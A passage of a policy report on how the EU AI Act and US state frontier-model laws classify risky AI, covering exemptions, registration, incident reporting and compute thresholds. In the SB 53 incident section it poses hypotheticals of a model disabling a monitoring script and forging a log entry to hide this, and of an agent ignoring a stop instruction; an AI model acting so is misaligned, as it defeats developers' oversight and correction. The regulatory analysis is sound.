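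Finally, the exception covers preparatory tasks. A system qualifies if it gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance before she considers a claim, because that information would be the same for any similar claim. It does not qualify if it evaluates the claim or recommends an outcome for that particular claimant.

The Commission can change these conditions. Under Article 6(6), it may add or modify a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that harmless systems are being classified as high-risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete one if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. To find either kind of evidence, the Commission will need records of how providers use the exception.

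### Profiling

The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, health, reliability or economic situation. A tool that ranks applicants by predicted performance profiles them, so its provider can't use the Article 6(3) exemption, even if it could present the ranking as preparatory.

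Under the profiling rule, most software that judges people cannot use the exception, which is left mainly to software that handles documents. The rule does not cover every use of personal data. Sorting people by age or height may not count as profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them. A customs system that assesses a shipment's risk from its route, container number and transport does not profile anyone either.

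Profiling can rule out the exception even when the person profiled is not the one the decision affects. The European Commission describes a system that compares hiring decisions with a company's past pattern and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The comparison alone might qualify for the exception, but evaluating the recruiters rules it out. An employer that wants to audit its hiring under the exception therefore has to examine the decisions without assessing the recruiters, which may be difficult if one recruiter is the source of the problem.

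### Adding a human reviewer

Under the draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under Article 6(2), because it does not change what the system is for. Human involvement can matter under Article 6(3), but only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. A provider cannot make a system exempt simply by requiring human review of its output.

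The Commission applies this strictly to hiring. It treats a matching tool as high-risk even if recruiters may override its rankings, because the scores are a primary input to their decisions. It treats background checks the same way when human review is "formally part of the process" but the software's labels heavily influence who advances. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so if oversight were enough for an exemption, a provider could avoid the other high-risk requirements by meeting that one.

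The EU differs sharply from California, where a qualified recruiter's review can take a tool outside the rules. In the EU, the tool remains high-risk however carefully the recruiter works. This gives a careful employer no credit at the classification stage, but the classification does not depend on what each recruiter does on a given day. The experiments on automation bias also support the EU's approach.

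A tool that only summarises applications is harder to classify. The Commission would probably exempt software that sorts degrees into standard categories, and it suggests that software which displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the listed use. It treats software as high-risk if it produces "competence profiles that condition shortlisting". A tool that uses a language model to write summaries could be high-risk or not, depending on what the summaries say. If they repeat dates and job titles, the provider has a good argument that the tool is not high-risk, but a phrase such as "strong leadership experience" looks more like an evaluation. Colorado's exclusion for summaries raises almost the same question.

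### Documentation and reclassification

A provider that uses the exception must write down the system's intended purpose, why it is on the Annex III list, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not involve profiling. The provider must give this assessment to a national authority on request. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy, so that an employer, for example, can see whether a vendor is relying on the exception.

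Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority that doubts the classification can evaluate the system. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements. Article 99 caps fines for breaches of a provider's main duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

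A provider with a plausible argument therefore has good reason to claim the exception. If no authority objects, it avoids the cost of the high-risk duties. If one does, the provider may only have to meet the duties it postponed, although redesigning a product that customers already use can be expensive. The threat of a fine mainly deters providers that know their classification is wrong and leave evidence of it.

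A provider can avoid even the paperwork by concluding that its product is not on the Annex III list, because Article 6(4) requires documentation and registration only for systems "referred to in Annex III". The difference between an exempt system and an unlisted one can be slight. The Commission considers software that drafts a job description from a recruiter's requirements to be on the list but exempts it as a narrow procedural task, so its provider must still document and register it. The Commission places software that checks a job advertisement for discriminatory wording outside the list, so its provider has neither duty. A provider in doubt will naturally prefer to say that its product is not on the list.

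### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. One amendment would have removed the duty to register systems that use the exception. Providers would still have had to write the assessment and show it to authorities on request, so the Commission could describe the change as cutting paperwork without changing any system's classification.

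*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, called this one of the most "dangerous and incoherent" parts of the proposal. Its strongest argument was that authorities can request a provider's assessment only if they know that the provider has exempted itself, and without registration they might not know.

The European Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register but reduced the information that providers must enter. According to EDRi, the public entry no longer has to include the reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is on the market. EDRi welcomed the decision to keep registration but objected that the change makes the database much less useful for scrutiny.

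The final text addresses EDRi's strongest argument, because an authority can find the entry and then demand the full assessment. Journalists, researchers and people affected by a system lose more, because they have no right to demand it. If they see only that a company considers its recruitment tool exempt, they can't judge the company's reasoning. Removing the list of countries also affects authorities, since an official in Portugal may not be able to tell from the entry whether anyone sells the system there.

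Keeping the reasons in the public entry would have been a small burden on providers. They have to write the reasons down anyway, and a summary of two or three sentences would usually disclose no trade secret. The Commission could also have seen which conditions providers rely on most, which it needs to know if it is going to revise them.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The same package delayed the duties for listed uses by sixteen months and those for Annex I products by a year. The European Union explains in the preamble to the amending regulation that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because standards, national authorities and conformity assessment procedures were not ready on time.

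The technical standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these requirements into specifications engineers can follow. If a provider meets a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it complies with the requirement that the standard covers. Without standards, each provider has to decide for itself what is adequate and defend that decision later.

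According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, appeared only in October 2026, and the others were still under development.

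The Commission's guidelines on classification were also late. Article 6(5) would have given providers six months to apply them before the duties began on 2 August 2026, but the draft appeared in May and left about eleven weeks. The amendments postponing the duties were nearly late too. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that Parliament adopted them on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal published them on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

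Besides administrative delay, Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) mentions "sustained industry pressure" as a reason for the postponement. EDRi argues that the EU should have dealt with late standards by giving authorities more resources and companies better guidance. It adds that the postponement does little for legal certainty, as companies still have to prepare.

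Missing standards are a good reason to postpone the technical requirements, because a provider that cannot find out what "appropriate" accuracy means may spend a lot on the wrong tests. They are a weaker reason to postpone classification, because nobody needs an accuracy standard to decide whether a tool profiles applicants. The EU could have made providers classify and register their systems first and meet the technical requirements later. Authorities would then have had a list of exempt systems before the expensive duties began, and the Commission would have learned where providers were confused. The best objection to this order is that the classification guidelines were late too, but a shorter delay would have solved that problem.

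Instead, the EU postponed both together, so nobody can yet know how many providers will use the exception or how often authorities will disagree with them.

### South Korea's confirmation procedure

Under Article 33 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, a company must first review whether its product or service uses high-impact AI. If it is unsure, it may ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm in advance, and the minister may consult a committee of experts. The EU's AI Act does not provide for a formal ruling on classification before sale, but the European Commission explains that a provider may put questions to its national authority or to the Commission's AI Act service desk.

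A company that makes a loan-screening tool would benefit from an official decision on whether the tool is high-risk before it pays for risk management and documentation. Small companies without specialist lawyers would benefit most. The ministry would also see which parts of the definition cause problems.

The procedure's main weakness is that companies choose whether to ask the ministry. A firm that expects an unwelcome answer can rely on its own review and hope that the ministry never checks. Some firms that are genuinely unsure may also decide not to ask because a request draws attention to their product. The procedure therefore does more to reduce uncertainty for cautious companies than to help the ministry find careless ones. If the ministry published its answers without naming the companies, other firms could use them as precedents, and fewer would need to ask.

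### Canada's scored assessment

Canada's bill on private-sector AI lapsed, but its federal agencies have worked under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. Before using such a system, an agency must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The questions cover topics such as the type of decision, the people affected, the data and how easily the agency can reverse the result.

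Each answer carries points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies. Level I covers scores up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75% and level IV up to 100%. If the agency earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from the risk score.

Suppose an agency's system for screening benefit claims scores 55%. That puts it at level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the agency has consulted widely, tested its data for bias and documented its procedures, it may earn the deduction. That would lower the score below 50% and move the system to level II, where it can make decisions without direct human involvement. Removing one of the main safeguards in this way is defensible if the preparation really makes errors less likely. But it also gives the agency a reason to answer the mitigation questions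 generously.

Scoring has a practical advantage over the EU's method because a system with a minor role gets light duties instead of none, so an agency gains less by arguing that its system is just below a threshold. Outsiders can also see which answers produced a score, because agencies must publish their completed assessments. But scoring does not solve the problem of measuring harm to rights. Deciding how many points an irreversible decision should add is a political judgement, even though the result looks like a calculation.

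Agencies complete the questionnaire themselves. The directive adds outside checks at the higher levels, where experts must review the system and publish at least a summary of their findings. These checks would be harder to impose on private companies, which have more to lose from publication. Agencies also have no competitors and don't profit directly from a low score, although they may want to finish a project quickly. California's state agencies report their own high-risk systems, and their experience shows that public bodies can have trouble with self-classification too.

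### How often the answer is unclear

In the best-known attempt to measure uncertainty about the EU definition, the German organisation appliedAI classified 106 AI systems in 2023. The systems were used in ordinary business functions such as personnel, marketing and accounting. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not give a clear answer for the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been from 18% to 58%. The Commission had assumed 5% to 15% in its 2021 impact assessment.

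These figures are now mainly of historical interest because appliedAI worked from a draft of the law, before legislators had settled the final Article 6(3) and before the Commission had published any examples. The 106 systems were also not a random sample of European AI, so the figures cannot show what share of all systems is high-risk. But the figures suggest that unclear cases were common among ordinary business tools.

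The proportion of unclear cases also does not measure how often people disagree, because two providers may feel certain about similar products and reach opposite conclusions. A better test would have several lawyers and several authorities independently classify systems from the same product descriptions, then compare their answers. The Commission could run this test on the appliedAI systems before it adopts the final guidelines, to see how much the 2026 draft has helped.

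The draft has probably reduced the number of unclear cases because it works through dozens of specific products. However, some of its examples are still hard to reconcile. The European Commission exempts a system that organises information from CVs in a database recruiters can search, but classifies a system as high-risk if it searches CV databases for the experience and skills a recruiter specifies and then produces a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the first system for "ten years' experience" will also get a short list of names and will not see the other candidates.

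The Commission might distinguish the two systems by saying that the recruiter does the filtering in the exempt one, while the high-risk one identifies the matches itself. That distinction works for a simple keyword search but not for a modern database that interprets the recruiter's request and orders the results by relevance. The Commission also seems unsure why the CV database is exempt. It describes the system's work as a narrow procedural task, which is the condition in point (a) of Article 6(3), but cites point (d), on preparatory tasks. The mistake would not change the outcome here, since meeting one condition is enough, but a provider has to state in its own assessment which condition applies and why.

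## How frontier-model laws define catastrophic and systemic risk

The developer of a large AI model can usually tell whether a frontier-model law applies from the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model and the company's revenue. This is much easier than deciding whether a hiring tool performs a "narrow procedural task". But many of the duties under these laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk" in California, New York and Illinois, or "systemic risk" in the EU, and both terms require considerable interpretation by developers.

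### Which models and companies SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The count covers all training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

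A model can cross SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations after its initial training. If a company spends 8×10^25 operations on the first run and another 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26. The law then covers the improved model, though it did not cover the first version.

A company is a "frontier developer" once it has trained such a model or started a training run that it intends to be large enough. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and tell the state about risks from using their models internally.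 Most requirements therefore apply only where both thresholds are met (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors but sells nothing is not "large", even if it trains one of the most powerful models. The Legislature wanted to exempt smaller companies, but a company that can pay for such a training run can surely afford to write a safety framework. The exemption is easier to defend for a company that crossed the computation threshold cheaply, which will become more common as chips improve.

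It is less clear whether a company that adapts someone else's model is a frontier developer. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download. If the original developer's computation counts, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. Airbnb might not know this, because Qwen's developer did not disclose how much computation it used.

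The statute's definition of a frontier developer, however, requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computation, which suggests that only Airbnb's own computation matters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) similarly says that under the same definition in New York, companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Curl also points out that under this reading, a start-up could fine-tune a powerful open-weight model and offer nearly the same capabilities as a frontier developer, with little oversight.

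### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the amount of harm and the way it comes about. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

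- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The casualty figure is hard to apply as a rule because it concerns events that have not happened. Nobody can say that a new model has a 0.3% chance of helping to kill 51 people, and SB 53 does not specify what probability is "material". In practice, the figure mainly helps developers identify which kinds of disaster to consider. Each developer then has to set, in its own framework, the capability thresholds at which a model could pose such a risk.

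The term "single incident" causes more problems because the statute does not define it. Suppose a model acting on its own defrauds 60,000 people of $20,000 each, for a total loss of $1.2 billion. The campaign passes the threshold if it counts as one incident, but not if each fraud is a separate incident. A court would probably treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, since otherwise almost no theft could qualify. Harm that accumulates slowly across unconnected users is harder to fit into the definition.

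The human oversight condition also excludes some cyberattacks. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to find a flaw in hospital software and write the attack code, then chooses the targets and launches each attack himself. If more than 50 patients die, the harm is large enough, but the attack probably does not fit the second route because a human directed it. It would fit if the model had run the same attack alone. The first route, which covers weapons, applies even when the model only assists a human. The Legislature may have wanted to avoid blaming developers for ordinary programming tools that criminals misuse, but it could have used "expert-level assistance" as a limit for cyberattacks too.

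SB 53 then excludes certain risks, starting with those from information that anyone could already find, in much the same form, somewhere "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook to claim the exclusion, but not a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion covers the information a model provides, but arguably not its help in applying that information. A published laboratory method can fail for many reasons, and a model that identifies the cause from a user's results provides help that the textbook does not.

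The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which matters if the armed forces use a frontier model as a weapon. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially, but this adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. Without this provision, a bad product launch that cut a company's market value by $2 billion might have counted as a catastrophe.

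### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 uses a separate term, "critical safety incident", for events that a developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The normal deadline is 15 days after discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An event qualifies if it is one of these:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
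2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under the first item until somebody was hurt. By then the developer might be unable to tell that the stolen model was involved. This is the weakest part of the definition, since a report is most useful before the thief has used the model.

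The third item has a much lower threshold than "catastrophic risk". One injured person is enough, even if no one else could have been hurt. However, SB 53 does not define loss of control. If an AI agent ignores an instruction to stop and overwrites a medical record, and a patient then receives the wrong drug, the developer could call this either a loss of control or an ordinary malfunction.

The item on deception is the only one that can cover an event in which nobody suffers harm, and the one most clearly written with AI safety research in mind. Suppose a model working on its developer's own code disables a monitoring script and writes a false log entry to hide this. If the developer set up the situation to test for this behavior, the event is not reportable. If it happened during ordinary work, the developer still has to decide whether it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.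 One developer might conclude that any such deception does, because a model that hides its actions from monitors could hide dangerous ones. Another might treat the false log entry as a minor fault. Both positions are arguable, and incidents in 2026 have made the question a practical one.

Deceiving a user does not qualify, however serious the consequences, because the deceptive techniques must be directed "against the frontier developer". Developers may report incidents involving less powerful models but do not have to.

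### What changed after SB 1047

The number 10^26 also appeared in SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill had no revenue test. It applied to a "covered model", which had to pass the computation threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. There would also have been a numerical test for Curl's question about Airbnb, because the bill covered some models that a company made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

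SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The cyberattack provision covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack as well as one that carried it out, so it would have applied to the case of the criminal who attacked hospitals. The bill also had a general category for other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 has no such category and covers only the routes to harm that it lists.

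SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, take reasonable care against critical harm and hire an auditor every year from 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier laws, notes that the bill also placed duties on companies that provide computing power. None of the newer bills the paper examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires developers to be able to shut a model down.

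According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected in 2024 that the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was deployed in a high-risk setting. That would be a good objection to a law about hiring software, but it is weaker here because a model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous even on an ordinary chat website. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same computation threshold, so the decisive change was probably in the duties the law imposed rather than in how it identified models.

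After the veto, Newsom convened the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes how SB 53 applies this approach by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. In July 2025, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, committee amendments added a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030, which would have taken the bill further towards verification. The Legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill, along with a power for the attorney general to update the definition of a covered developer.

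### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began with its own definitions. According to JD Supra, the version signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models that cost more than $5 million and were made from these large models by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that "critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, and that developers could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of it.

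Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced all of this with California's wording. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and frontier model almost word for word. The change lowered New York's casualty threshold from 100 people to 51, but removed the rule on distilled models and the prohibition on deployment. The act applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

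New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Its safety framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each required topic, whereas California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. A company could satisfy California's law with a statement of general principles, but New York's wording gives a regulator better grounds to ask for thresholds, tests and names of responsible staff.

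*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits. As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same computation, revenue and harm thresholds as SB 53, as well as the same routes to harm and four kinds of incident. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The definition of a frontier developer differs slightly, which could matter to companies that adapt other people's models. Illinois defines one as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and omits California's words about the computing power that person has used. This makes it slightly easier to argue that the original developer's computation counts toward the threshold.

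A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The audit report must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's transparency section, and describe any material deviations and the strength of the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

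The act requires a company to follow its own framework, and the audit checks whether it did, not whether the model is safe. An auditor can find that the company skipped a promised test for biological weapons knowledge. But if the framework promises only an easy test, the company can pass the audit by running that test. The requirement still adds to California's law, because outsiders currently have to take a company's word that it ran its tests.

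| Law | Models covered | Companies with the main duties | Harm threshold | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Any developer of such a model | Mass casualties or $500 million | Yearly from 2026 |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Optional |
| RAISE, as first signed | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some distilled models | Large developers | At least 100 people or $1 billion | None |
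| RAISE, as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Optional |
| Illinois | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Yearly from 2028 |

California legislated on AI audits again in September 2026 but left the definitions in SB 53 unchanged. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets out the chaptered text, under which a state agency must develop criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit is relevant but not conclusive. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but has no comparable official standards for auditors.

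### Systemic risk in the EU

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on a model. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage.

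Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. A developer might say that it trained its model only on images of the night sky. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk, and the provider may ask for a reassessment after six months.

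The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market because of its reach. American state laws have no similar provision, so a very efficient model that used 9×10^25 operations remains outside SB 53 however capable it is.

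Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations, the threshold is 4×10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes "systemic risk" more specific. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks:

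- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, including help that makes large-scale attacks easier for human attackers
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

The first two resemble routes in SB 53. The third is broader because it covers a criminal who uses a model to attack hospitals. The fourth has no counterpart in the American laws. A model that covertly shifted millions of votes might pose a systemic risk in the EU, but it would pose a catastrophic risk in California only if it also killed or injured people or destroyed property by one of the routes SB 53 lists. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four.

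The Code also treats stolen weights differently. It expects a provider to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within about five days, even if nobody is injured. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current American state law. This breadth creates uncertainty, because a significant effect on "society as a whole" is much vaguer than an event that kills 51 people. The Code's four named risks reduce that uncertainty for signatories, but the Code can't change the Act's definition.

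### How to estimate training computation

A developer can estimate the computation for training a typical language model with a short formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token.

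A model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, requires an estimated 6 × (4×10^10) × (2×10^13) = 4.8×10^24 floating-point operations to train. The table compares this model with two larger ones.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | EU presumption (10^25) | SB 53, RAISE and Illinois (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^10 | 2×10^13 | 4.8×10^24 | Below | Below |
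| 10^11 | 3×10^13 | 1.8×10^25 | Above | Below |
| 5×10^11 | 4×10^13 | 1.2×10^26 | Above | Above |

The largest model in the table has 12.5 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on twice as many tokens, so its training used 25 times as much computation (12.5 × 2).

For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. If the largest model in the table used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take about 1.2×10^25 operations, still above the EU threshold but far below the American one. The formula also covers only the initial training, so the developer has to add the operations used in reinforcement learning and other later stages.

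A developer can check the result from its hardware. For example, if it trains on 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity, the chips perform 10^19 useful operations per second and reach 10^26 in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. An engineer can do this calculation before the run begins, and a regulator with the electricity and rental records could repeat it afterwards.

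### Is computation a good proxy for danger?

The laws use training computation as a proxy for risk because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because the alternatives are harder to apply. For example, a developer can test a model's knowledge of virology only once the model exists. By then it may already be in use inside the company, where some of the risks in SB 53 arise. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a capability, and a company that wants to stay outside a law has no reason to try hard.

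SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A computation threshold does well on these three criteria, but less well on the review's main aim of keeping the definition focused on models at the frontier of AI development.

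Computation becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI models, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first took 1.2×10^26 operations takes 1.5×10^25 two years later, after three halvings. Eight months after that, it takes 7.5×10^24, so a model below even the EU threshold could have the same capability, along with any danger it poses.

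Distillation can have the same effect much faster. If a company used the largest model in the table to teach the smallest, the student might learn much of what the teacher can do, although its own training took only 4.8×10^24 operations. Curl suggests that California may need to add the teacher's computation to the student's. He also writes that the Department of Technology can update the definition, but under the statute it can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

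The EU partly deals with this already, because the preamble to the AI Act counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the 500-billion-parameter teacher generated all 20 trillion of the student's training tokens, it would use about 2×10^25 operations. Adding the student's own training brings the total to about 2.5×10^25, and the EU presumption applies. If the teacher generated only a tenth of the tokens, the total would be about 6.8×10^24 and the presumption would not apply. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other changes to "a preceding foundation model", a phrase that does not obviously describe a teacher whose output is used to train a different model.

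New York's original rule for distilled models was a more direct solution, but the amendments unfortunately removed it. Its $5 million cost threshold excluded students and hobbyists. The main practical difficulty is that when one company distils another's model without permission, neither the original model's owner nor a regulator may know.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Two customers can get very different capabilities from the same model, depending on how much each spends. Neither threshold includes this additional computation. A developer could test its model with ample computation before release, and a sensible safety framework would require that, but the law requires a framework only if the training run already brought the model within its scope.

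Supporters of the thresholds can reply that computation is only a first filter. It determines which developers must look for dangerous capabilities, and the developers' own assessments then determine what precautions each model needs. A rough filter is acceptable if the duties it triggers are light. This is a fair defence of SB 53 when the filter catches a harmless model, because the developer only has to do some paperwork. It doesn't help when the filter misses a dangerous model, and the EU's power to designate smaller models handles that case better. However, a small developer may learn about its duties under designation only after it has built the product.

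Another reply is that the largest developers can use efficient methods too. When training becomes more efficient, these companies usually build more capable models with the same hardware, so new dangers still tend to appear first above the threshold. Smaller developers reach the same capabilities later, when the risks are better understood. This argument supports using computation to find new risks, which is SB 53's main purpose. But a risk can be recognised before anyone has found a defence against it.

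### How many models the thresholds cover

Public counts depend on outside estimates because many developers no longer publish their training computation. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by June 2025. In October 2025, outside analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment thought only a few models exceeded 10^26. Both numbers have certainly risen since. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that there would be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

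Official figures should improve. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill requires a state agency to publish, starting in 2027, the names of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. This will provide a count of companies, which measures the law's burden better than a count of models because a company with a dozen covered models needs only one framework.

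As these numbers grow, the California Department of Technology must make a difficult choice about whether to recommend a higher threshold. It stopped taking comments on the definitions in June 2026 and must send its first recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. The threshold should rise if the law is meant to follow the frontier, because a model trained with 10^26 operations will soon be ordinary. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends on whether California keeps updating what "frontier" means. But a higher threshold could exempt models that are just as dangerous as before, which is a problem if the law is meant to prevent catastrophes. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

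A threshold could instead move automatically, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expected such a test to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on how much computation its competitors had used, which they often keep secret. It seems better to leave the threshold at 10^26 for now. The revenue test already spares smaller companies most of the work, and a large developer that has written a framework for its newest model can apply it to an older one with little extra effort.

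## What an enforcer has to prove

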